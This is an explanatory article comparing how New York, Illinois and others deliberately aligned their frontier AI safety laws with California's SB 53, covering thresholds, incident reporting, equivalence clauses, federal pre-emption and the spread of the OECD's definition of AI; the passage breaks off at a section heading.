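# Deliberate Alignment of AI Laws Between Jurisdictions

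## What it means to synchronise AI laws

In March 2026 New York rewrote its law on the most capable AI models to match one that California had passed six months earlier. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the two acts by the law firm Cooley, found that New York had adopted California's definitions of a covered model, a covered company and a catastrophic risk, in places nearly word for word. No agreement between the two states required this, and New York can amend its law again at any time.

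In regulatory synchronisation, one jurisdiction deliberately matches another's dates, definitions or technical requirements through its own law rather than under a treaty. Governments have done this for decades in fields such as banking and export control. The method is of interest for AI mainly because, as of late 2026, no treaty specifies when developers of the most capable models (usually called frontier models) must test them or which accidents they must report.

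In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) use a broader term, regulatory interoperability, for "the intentional overlap and consistency between rules". Their term also covers a government that brings its policy into line with an international body's principles, which need not involve any law. They note that a legislature that replicates an existing rule makes the regulatory landscape simpler but also entrenches the rule. If California has set a threshold in the wrong place, for example, every state that copies it repeats the mistake.

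### The main laws

Most of these laws identify the most capable models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

- The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and to publish a summary of their training data. Models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, carry further duties of evaluation, risk mitigation, cybersecurity and incident reporting, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce all of this from August 2026.
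- The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, spells out how a developer can meet those duties. Signing is voluntary.
- California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models above 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million must publish a safety framework and keep to it, and all frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state.
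- New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), which Governor Kathy Hochul first signed in December 2025 and then signed again in amended form in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes much the same duties as SB 53 and gives a new office in the state's financial regulator the job of overseeing them.
- Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026 and also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that its framework and audit duties wait until 2028. It is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year.
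- South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It covers AI much more widely than the American state laws do, with safety duties for the largest models (a decree sets the line at 10^26 FLOP) alongside rules on labelling and on high-impact uses.

The United States has no comprehensive federal counterpart, according to White & Case's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI rules around the world. The EU's threshold for training compute is also lower than the states', so a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train falls under the EU's systemic-risk duties but under none of the three state laws.

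### What synchronisation is not

Unlike a treaty, synchronisation creates no obligations between the parties. California promised New York nothing in return for the rewrite, and if New York's law diverges again, California has no legal claim against it. American states can make interstate compacts, which resemble treaties, but New York used an ordinary amending act. The theory of informal agreements addresses whether aligned laws can still serve some of a treaty's functions.

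Laws can also come to resemble each other without anyone intending it, because legislators read the same research or hear from the same lobbyists. This is easy to mistake for copying. New York's act and California's share a threshold of 10^26 operations, but that is poor evidence of synchronisation. According to Cooley, New York's original bill already used that figure, together with a test of training cost that the rewrite removed. The legislature had passed that bill before SB 53 became law. The shared $500 million revenue threshold is good evidence, because it replaced a quite different test based on spending on compute.

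Companies can also make practice uniform where the laws differ. A firm that faces several rules may follow the strictest one everywhere, an approach White & Case call the "highest common denominator". The same mechanism is half of the disputed "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules abroad. New York allows 72 hours for an incident report and California 15 days, so a company that files with both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines without either state amending its law. Much of the incentive to do this comes from market size. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports an estimate by Illinois lawmakers that the three states hold about 20% of the US population but 40% of its AI market.

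Recognition is closer to synchronisation. A jurisdiction keeps its own text but accepts compliance with another jurisdiction's rule as sufficient, through an equivalence clause. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate Illinois bill, contains an unusually broad example. As introduced, it would protect developers from liability for certain catastrophic harms if they had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the basis for the Code of Practice. Compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework would also count.

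If a clause in Illinois law refers to the EU's requirements, later EU revisions can apply in Illinois automatically, whereas copied text stays the same when the EU revises the original. Recognition requires someone to decide what counts as similar, and two officials may well decide differently.

The enacted laws use both methods. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule is then treated as compliant with California's for as long as it does so, and if it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California's. New York copied this clause along with the rest, so the two states have synchronised their provisions for recognising a third party's law.

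Finally, a higher authority can impose uniformity. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, which is called pre-emption. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it in turn pre-empts any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

States were legislating under the threat of federal pre-emption. Hochul signed the first RAISE Act a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to act. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, thought pre-emption was most likely to come from Congress, because the federal communications regulator named in the order probably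 lacks the authority. They also argued that alignment weakens the case for pre-emption, because developers do not yet face the conflicting state rules that its advocates had predicted. If they are right, avoiding pre-emption gives states a reason to match each other's laws that has little to do with safety or trade.

### What legislators can align

The simplest thing to match is the date on which laws take effect. A shared date spares companies a period in which a rule applies in one market but not another. Illinois's act takes effect on the same day as New York's, but this may be a coincidence because many state laws start on 1 January.

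Definitions and thresholds determine who and what a law covers. All three state laws, for example, define a "catastrophic risk" as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Matching definitions and thresholds matters more than matching dates, because a company that a law doesn't cover has no duties under it on any date.

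Technical standards specify how to do what the law requires, such as how to run a test or secure a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour). Lawmakers can align two laws by citing the same standard in both. The state laws do this only loosely. California and New York both require large developers to describe how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. Both leave the choice of standard to the company, so two companies could obey identical statutes while running quite different tests.

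### Four tests of a case

Lawyers who read the same statutes can disagree about how closely those statutes align. Davis Wright Tremaine describe the laws of California, New York and Illinois as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national standard. In the same month, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois had added to "an emerging patchwork". The three laws have similar definitions, which fits the first description, but only Illinois requires a yearly audit, which fits the second. Four tests make such judgements depend less on which provisions a reader emphasises.

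Drafting history is the best evidence that one jurisdiction intended to match another's law. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that New York Governor Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal almost identical to California's SB 53. When she signed the bill, she spoke of "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". This shows that New York meant to match California, but its reasons are much less clear. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that Hochul never publicly explained the shift, and they guess that California's approach looked less likely to provoke the industry.

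Statements from the jurisdiction that others copy are weak evidence of deliberate alignment. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) called the law "a model for the nation to follow", but governors commonly praise the bills they sign in such terms. Industry support is suggestive at best. Tech:NYC (2025), which speaks for New York's technology companies, welcomed the alignment as a step away from "patchwork policy", and Dougherty quotes an OpenAI representative telling Illinois senators that the company favoured "aligned frameworks" among the three states. Companies wanted this outcome, but legislators may not have chosen it for the same reasons.

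Two laws can use the same term for different things, which a comparison of their headings would miss. Even within a single act, SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. In the part on reporting to the state, theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. In the part that protects whistleblowers, the term also covers theft that results in damage to property.

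The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines four kinds of critical safety incident in the same words as California's reporting rules, but the duty to report them differs. California gives developers 15 days from the discovery of an incident, whereas New York gives them 72 hours, which can start as soon as they have enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The states therefore also differ on how sure a developer must be before it has to report. Internationally, even basic terms often match only in part. White & Case describe the EU's definition of an AI system as based on, but not identical to, that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

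Laws with matching text can diverge when either jurisdiction amends its own. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. Its recommendations must align with any definition in federal law, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53, but they don't have to align with New York's definitions. If California's legislature adopts a recommendation, New York's definitions will stay the same until New York passes another bill, because New York copied California's wording instead of referring to its statute.

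New York could also be the one to change its rules. Its new office has broad rulemaking power and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". Cooley find no equivalent power in California. Routine administration could undo the alignment that the governor and legislators had to negotiate, without anyone deciding to end it.

Identical laws give very different protection if one state enforces its law and the other only files reports. There is almost no record of enforcement yet, because only California's law was in force during 2026 and its first annual summary of incidents is not due until 2027. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that the states have the capacity to enforce these laws, and note that neither California's act nor New York's specifies how officials should analyse the reports they receive.

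Illinois's auditors will help somewhat, but they check only the company. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped to shape the bill, told Dougherty that an auditor could confirm that a developer had followed its own safety framework exactly and the model might still be "a risky thing to have out in the world". Nobody is responsible for checking how the states enforce their laws. In both California and New York, only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. New York's office may pass incident reports to other government bodies, presumably including California's, but neither law gives one state any say over how the other enforces.

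## New York and Illinois match California's frontier AI law

In mid-2025 California and New York were heading towards quite different laws. The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed on 12 June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing some models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's milder SB 53 on 29 September. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE on 19 December on condition that legislators amend it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which replaced most of the bill with California's text. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, which borrows from both states' laws and adds a yearly audit.

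### How a New York governor gets a bill rewritten

A governor of New York can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot edit it. The governor can, however, use the threat of a veto to negotiate changes known as chapter amendments. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the governor signs the original bill, and in return legislative leaders introduce a second bill with the changes the governor requested. Berman and Oberfield (2025) write in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that Hochul has used this process actively.

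Hochul reportedly threatened to veto RAISE unless lawmakers replaced its entire text with that of SB 53. Route Fifty reported that she at first treated this demand as her best offer, and that the two sides seemed deadlocked. The sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, eventually accepted California's text as the base and won back several provisions. Lawmakers introduced the amending bill in January 2026, the day before the new session opened.

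The procedure depends a good deal on trust, because only a political promise obliged the legislature to replace the strict June text that Hochul signed in December. That text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it. Hochul signed the amendments, which move the start to 1 January 2027, on 27 March. On a plain reading, New York's original act was therefore in force for about a week, though this probably made no practical difference.

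Hochul never publicly explained why she preferred California's text, but her approval memo suggests a reason. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The complaint was fair in part, since the June text required developers to implement "appropriate safeguards" against "unreasonable risk" without defining either phrase. But a $10 million fine is as specific as a $1 million fine, so vagueness can't explain why the maximum fines fell by 90%.

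### What New York gave up and what it kept

The biggest loss was the ban on unsafe releases. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that passed in June, barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended act has no such ban. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so if the framework permits a risky release, the release itself does not violate the act.

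New York also replaced its test of which companies the law covers with California's, which is based on revenue. The June bill applied to anyone who had trained a frontier model and spent a total of more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Route Fifty pointed out that the revenue test favours companies that have raised huge sums from investors but sell very little, as well as developers in countries such as China, where revenues are generally lower.

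The June bill also defined reportable incidents more broadly. A developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Under California's wording, which New York adopted, theft as such counts only once it results in death or bodily injury. The loss of other provisions attracted less attention. The June bill would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and it would have let the attorney general seek an injunction as well as a fine.

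The amendments also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what the June bill allowed. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million, and each later one $3 million. For a company that barely meets the $500 million revenue test, the new maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

Cooley also lists a yearly audit and whistleblower protections among the provisions New York dropped in 2026. The bill that passed in June 2025 contains neither, so Hochul's amendments cannot have removed them.

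California's text was stronger than the June bill in some respects. The June bill counted a harm as critical if it killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, while California's threshold is more than 50. The June bill placed duties only on large developers, but the amended act also makes smaller frontier developers report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. It also requires large developers to send the state summaries, every three months by default, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The June bill had no such requirement, even though a company's most capable model may well be one it has not released.

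The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, despite efforts to extend it to 15 days. They also changed the wording of California's framework clause, under which a developer describes how it "approaches" each risk topic. New York's version requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. An attorney general might find New York's wording easier to enforce, because a company can have an approach to a risk while doing little to reduce it.

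The new office in the Department of Financial Services is a larger gain. The New York State Senate's text of the amended act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement with the office and pay a share of its costs. The statement names the company's owners and three contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for such companies, but the state will at least have a list of the companies it regulates and some money to regulate them. Route Fifty quoted Bores as saying that the sponsors had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety".

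### The three acts compared

The comparison below relies on the statutes because much of the commentary from before March 2026 gives New York figures that have since been superseded. For Illinois, it uses the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final act. The bill's penalties and dates match those in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, which summarizes the act as signed.

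| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations; no express territorial limit | Models above 10^26 operations that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state; exempts academic research | Models above 10^26 operations; no general territorial limit |
| Revenue test for the full duties | Over $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
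| Published safety framework | Yes, on ten topics | Yes, on the same ten topics, "in detail" | Yes, on the same ten topics, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Supervising office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
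| Registration | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois clearly worked from both earlier acts. Its whistleblower section and the verb "approaches" come from California. The registration rule, the two levels of penalty and the 72-hour deadline come from New York. Illinois also copied a drafting error from New York's act, which defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" but applies its penalty for failing to register to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term it never defines.

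Illinois added the audit, which checks whether a large developer has complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version. The state can ask for access to the report, but that copy may also be redacted.

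All three acts require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, but their main penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up that trains a model above the threshold, earns $400 million a year and hides an incident has broken the law in three states, but none of the acts provides a fine for it. California's legislature may have meant to be lenient with small companies. But New York's June bill would have treated a start-up that had spent over $100 million on training as a large developer and made it liable to fines. New York lost that coverage when it adopted California's text.

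### Industry pressure, pre-emption and market size

There is good evidence that industry pressure drove New York's alignment. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from technology companies and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Berman and Oberfield say that companies "aggressively asserted their views" and so led Hochul to temper the bill. The deal fits these accounts, because developers would most want to remove the release ban and the large fines. Companies did not get everything they wanted, as the reporting deadline shows.

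Industry had also influenced the text that Hochul chose. Route Fifty reported that SB 53 became law only after significant changes that AI developers had asked for. New York thus adopted the result of lobbying in California, in which its own legislators had no part. Any legislature that copies a statute runs this risk, which is harder to notice than a bad threshold because the provisions that drafters removed don't appear in the statute.

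Fear of pre-emption is a weaker explanation. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal funds, and Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, credits it with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. But according to Phillips-Robins and Singer, a leaked draft of the order had named SB 53 as an example of the "burdensome" laws it was meant to stop. A governor trying to avoid conflict with the White House would be unlikely to copy that law. The published order omitted the example, which made copying SB 53 safer, but Berman and Oberfield still saw the signing as an apparent act of defiance.

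Congress did not seem to be much of a threat to state AI laws either, since the Senate had voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on them from a budget bill. The order did not seem to deter Illinois legislators, who passed the country's first audit mandate about half a year after it. By June 2026, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the warning.

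Supporters in Illinois made a more ambitious argument, that three states with about 40% of the country's AI market could together set a national standard. Dunne agrees that they may, because developers will probably follow the strictest common rules wherever their customers are. Setting a national standard is a believable motive, at least for Illinois, whose lawmakers produced the 40% estimate.

The three states' combined market share is less convincing as an account of what the matching achieves. A safety framework that a company publishes online to comply with California's law is available to everyone, so California could set that standard alone. New York and Illinois added to the standard mainly by departing from California's text, with faster incident reports, registration and audits. They also gave two more attorneys general the power to sue, and perhaps added some influence in Washington.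 These effects depend little on whether the three states hold 40% of the market or 30%.

### Copying without a plan

Dunne describes the three laws as "what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set", in which California's provides transparency, New York's provides incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois's provides the audit. This description fits the finished statutes better than it fits how they came about.

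New York and Illinois matched California's law deliberately. Hochul began with California's text, and Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says SB 315 was "modeled after similar laws in California and New York". Coordination would require something more, such as an agreement on who would add what, and the history of New York's act suggests there was none. New York's legislature had passed a different kind of law before SB 53 was in final form, Hochul forced the change, and the oversight office came out of the bargaining that followed. California already had an incident-reporting duty, so it had not left that part for New York to add.

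The evidence of a deliberate plan to align these laws is stronger for OpenAI than for any state. The company asked Newsom in 2025 to align California's rules with European and federal ones, told Illinois senators in 2026 that it favoured aligned state laws, and then proposed that Congress adopt the result. This doesn't mean that OpenAI wrote the laws, and Illinois's audit requirement suggests that legislators were willing to go further than the shared template.

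Legislators in other states have proposed similar bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three acts. Phillips-Robins and Singer mention another bill in Utah.

California's law may soon diverge from those of New York and Illinois. On 18 November 2026 Newsom proposed mandatory third-party oversight, baseline safety standards, emergency powers to shut AI systems down and a cap on recursive self-improvement (AI systems that improve themselves), according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). If the legislature agrees, California will move closer to Illinois on outside oversight but further from both states on nearly everything else. New York's definitions, which its legislators copied from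 California only in March, would still match California's, but California's law would be considerably stricter.

### Clauses that defer to federal rules

All three acts have an equivalence clause for federal rules. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) says the states are legislating "with future federal regulation in mind". The clauses are worded similarly but differ in how much state authority they cede to federal rules.

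California's provision for deferring to federal rules covers only the reporting of critical safety incidents, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. It does not affect the duties on safety frameworks, transparency reports and whistleblowers. The federal rule must be equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The Office of Emergency Services must revoke the rule's designation if it stops qualifying.

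The federal document can be guidance as well as law. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that a federal agency without the power to override the states could still publish voluntary guidance on reporting, which the states could then accept. A developer that chose to comply this way would be bound by the guidance, because breaking it would violate the state act.

Under California's clause, the federal rule "does not need to require critical safety incident reporting to the State of California", and nothing else in the clause requires the developer to send the state a copy. California could designate a federal rule and then learn of incidents only if federal officials chose to pass the reports on. New York copied the clause but added a requirement that developers who report to federal authorities send the same reports to New York's office at the same time. This is probably the best example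 in the three acts of a state improving on what it copied.

Illinois's clause goes much further because it covers the whole act, so a developer that followed a designated federal rule could be exempt from Illinois's own framework, reporting and audit requirements. The conditions are also harder to meet. The federal rule must reduce catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways and require independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's. Under the bill, the agency "shall" designate one or more such rules, whereas the California and New York laws use "may". Congress had enacted no comprehensive framework as of September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, so the agency may have a duty to designate a rule when none exists.

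This kind of recognition applies only to federal rules. None of the acts accepts compliance with another state's law, even where the wording is identical, so a developer must report the same incident separately in all three states.

California also favours federal rules when it revises its definitions. In its yearly recommendations, the Department of Technology must "take into account" similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, but it is required to align only with federal definitions. It is unclear whether the EU's lower compute threshold counts as an international standard, because the AI Act is a foreign law rather than a standard in the usual sense. The department must also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them. These criteria might matter more than the international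 ones, because they favour a fixed number over a judgement about a model's abilities.

New York's office and Illinois's agency will also recommend changes to their own acts, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively. Their instructions don't mention other jurisdictions' thresholds, federal or foreign. Three agencies will therefore review what is now a common text on three different timetables, and none has to consider whether its proposals would make the laws diverge. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 have ramifications well beyond the state. That will depend partly on whether New York and Illinois choose to keep tracking those choices.

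### OpenAI's proposal to count Europe's code as compliance

Seven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI asked for a much broader form of recognition. Its head of global affairs made the request in a letter dated 11 August 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI wanted California to treat a developer as compliant with its state requirements if the developer had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or entered into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. The obvious candidate was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models for the federal government.

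Lehane's best argument is that some tests of a model's dangerous abilities need classified knowledge, for example about weapons, which a state emergency office does not have. On this view, a state that cares about safety should push developers towards the bodies that can run such tests. He also argued that the Code already contained requirements similar to those California was considering, so a separate state regime would add paperwork but little protection. And he warned that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies while Chinese competitors ignored them.

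The argument about competence is persuasive, since outside observers also doubt that the states can do much with the reports they receive. The argument about China is weaker, because a Chinese developer that ignores Californian law can ignore a voluntary European code just as easily. That argument supports having fewer rules in general and has little to do with which rules California should recognise.

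The most basic objection to the proposal is that a developer would qualify by signing, whatever it did afterwards. In the letter, Lehane asks California to consider developers compliant "when they sign onto" a framework, but does not say what happens if a signatory then breaks its commitments. Both routes are also voluntary. If a company left the Code, or a federal agency under new leadership let its agreements lapse, California would lose that protection unless its legislature had planned for this.

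The two routes also differ from each other and from SB 53. An agreement to let federal experts test a model for national-security risks is useful, but it does not have to require the company to publish a safety framework, report accidents or protect employees who raise concerns. Under the letter's proposal, the weaker route would be enough. Any incident reports would go to Brussels or Washington instead of California, and the state's attorney general would have no state requirements to enforce against the company.

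OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome. According to the letter, it had announced the week before that it would sign the Code and had already committed to working with CAISI, so under its proposal it would have met California's requirements from the first day without doing anything new. The proposal could still have been right, but a legislator could reasonably have asked what it would add to Californians' safety.

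California enacted a much narrower provision. SB 53 does not mention the Code of Practice, and a testing agreement does not excuse a developer from any of its duties. The equivalence clause still allows for recognition of a federal rule, but an official must judge the rule's substance, and a developer that breaks the rule is liable under state law. It is uncertain whether the clause was a response to the letter, but it addresses most of the objections, except that California may still never see the reports.

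### Federal bills built on the state laws

In 2025 OpenAI had wanted a state to defer to rules made elsewhere, but by 2026 it wanted the federal government to adopt rules made by states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the company's plan for "reverse federalism", under which Congress would write the state laws, including SB 53, RAISE and the still pending SB 315, into federal law and then pre-empt the states. A stronger CAISI would evaluate frontier models and measure how far AI systems were improving themselves. Both the 2025 and 2026 plans would have given developers one main set of duties.

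On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Dunne, it would turn the shared state template into a single federal framework and pre-empt other state law. Developers would report on their safety measures and incidents to the director of CAISI.

The draft also goes further than the state laws. CAISI would license independent organisations to audit the development of large models, whereas Illinois lets each company choose any competent, independent auditor. Dunne compares the draft to American product-safety law and says it would require a third-party assessment before a system reaches the market. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE has a similar requirement, and Illinois's auditors check compliance once a year, regardless of what the company is about to release.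 If Dunne's reading is right, a federal law could restore a little of what New York lost when it dropped its release ban, although requiring an assessment is not the same as having the power to block a release.

The draft complicates Phillips-Robins and Singer's view that alignment weakens the case for pre-emption. Alignment may make a federal law less urgent, but it also makes one easier to draft. Congress would struggle to combine three incompatible laws, but the states have produced a text that legislators have already debated and that OpenAI says it can accept. As state laws become more alike, a federal law that copied them would also seem to take less away.

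A federal act that pre-empted state rules on frontier models would take away states' power to add more requirements. It could block California's November proposals, which go well beyond the common template, before they took effect. A federal act that set only a minimum would leave room for the proposals, as would a rule that states recognised under their equivalence clauses.

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI framework by September 2026, when Morrison Foerster reviewed the state clauses. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. The New York and Illinois acts take effect the same week.

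## Shared definitions of AI and of a frontier model

California's definition of an AI model largely follows one written by the OECD, which cannot make laws. California's threshold for a frontier model, 10^26 operations, comes from a federal executive order that President Trump has since revoked. Both the definition and the threshold have spread well beyond California. The OECD's wording has lasted for years, but governments interpret it differently. The threshold leaves less room for interpretation but goes out of date much faster.

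### How the OECD's definition spread

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. Member countries revised the definition in November 2023, and an OECD post explains each change. Objectives can now be implicit, because a model such as ChatGPT acquires some of its objectives from human text and feedback rather than from a programmer's instructions. They added the word "content" to make clear that the definition includes generative AI. A new phrase, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", emphasizes the role of data and rules. They also replaced "real" with "physical", partly to match other international texts.

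According to the post, the OECD also wanted to align the definition with the rules then taking shape in the EU and Japan. It thus revised the text partly so that legislators could adopt it.

The EU did so almost at once. Its 2021 proposal defined AI as software built with techniques from a list, such as machine learning and statistical methods. The enacted definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, has no list and uses nearly all of the OECD's words. The European Commission's *Recital 12*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, says the definition should be "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations, partly to help rules converge, which is unusually direct evidence of deliberate matching. Some comparisons miss the change. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* of EU, Korean and Japanese law prints the 2021 wording as if it were in force, which makes the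 EU's definition look much further from the OECD's than it is.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, used the OECD's definition in its 2024 treaty on AI. In the treaty's explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) said the drafters chose it for its quality and to harmonise terminology. States that join a treaty take on obligations, so this isn't synchronisation in the strict sense, but no rule obliged the drafters to use it.

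Canada's government tried to adopt the definition through ordinary legislation, proposing amendments to its AI bill in November 2023. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), the responsible department, explained to a parliamentary committee that businesses had complained about the cost of dealing with different definitions in different countries, and that it wanted Canada's rules to work alongside those of the country's main trading partners. It added that Canada had played a leading role in the OECD's discussions. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

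In the United States, Colorado's 2024 AI act and California's SB 53 both use the OECD's revised language about inference and "explicit or implicit" objectives. A 2020 federal statute had adopted much of the OECD's 2019 definition, and President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 relied on that statute. The OECD replaced that definition nine days after the order, but the statute did not change.

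### How closely the texts match

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the EU's definition into seven elements, which can also be used to compare the other texts.

| Element | OECD (2023) | EU AI Act | Council of Europe treaty | Canada's amendment | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Machine-based | Same | Same | "Technological" | "Engineered or machine-based" |
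| Autonomy | Varies between systems | "Designed to operate with varying levels" | As OECD | Absent | Varies |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | Varies between systems | "May exhibit" it | As OECD | Absent | Absent |
| Objectives | Explicit or implicit | Same | Same | Absent | Same |
| Inference | From input, how to generate outputs | Same | Same | "Makes inferences", using a model | Same |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Same | Same | Same, without "content" | No examples |
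| Effect | Can influence physical or virtual environments | Same | "May influence" them | Absent | Same |

The first three texts differ mainly on autonomy. The OECD dropped the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels" because readers could take it to mean a single system whose autonomy changes over time. The EU kept it. The Commission treats some autonomy as a condition for being an AI system, whereas the OECD says only that systems differ in autonomy. Adaptiveness is optional in the EU definition, as the word "may" suggests.

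Canada's version was much looser. Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023), a law firm's bulletin, describes it as taken from the OECD's definition, but Canada's wording omits four of the seven elements. The department claimed only that the new wording would "more closely align" with the OECD's. That was fair, because the original bill had covered any system that processed data at least partly autonomously using a neural network, machine learning "or another technique", and the amendment replaced that list with inference, the OECD's central idea.

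Unlike the OECD's definition, the one in South Korea's AI Basic Act compares AI with humans. In the Future of Privacy Forum's translation, the Act defines AI as a system that simulates human cognitive processes, such as perception, reasoning and learning, and can process information and make decisions autonomously. A program that forecasts a factory's electricity use fits the OECD's definition quite easily because it infers outputs from inputs, but whether it simulates human cognition is debatable.

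The Korean act defines an "AI system" separately, in terms much closer to the OECD's, and mentions inference, autonomy and adaptiveness. But that definition covers systems based on AI, so the comparison with humans in the act's definition of AI still matters. Japan's AI Promotion Act likewise refers to technologies that substitute for human cognition, reasoning and judgment, even though alignment with Japan was one of the OECD's stated aims. The wording matters less in Japan because the act imposes no penalties.

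### How guidance narrows the same words

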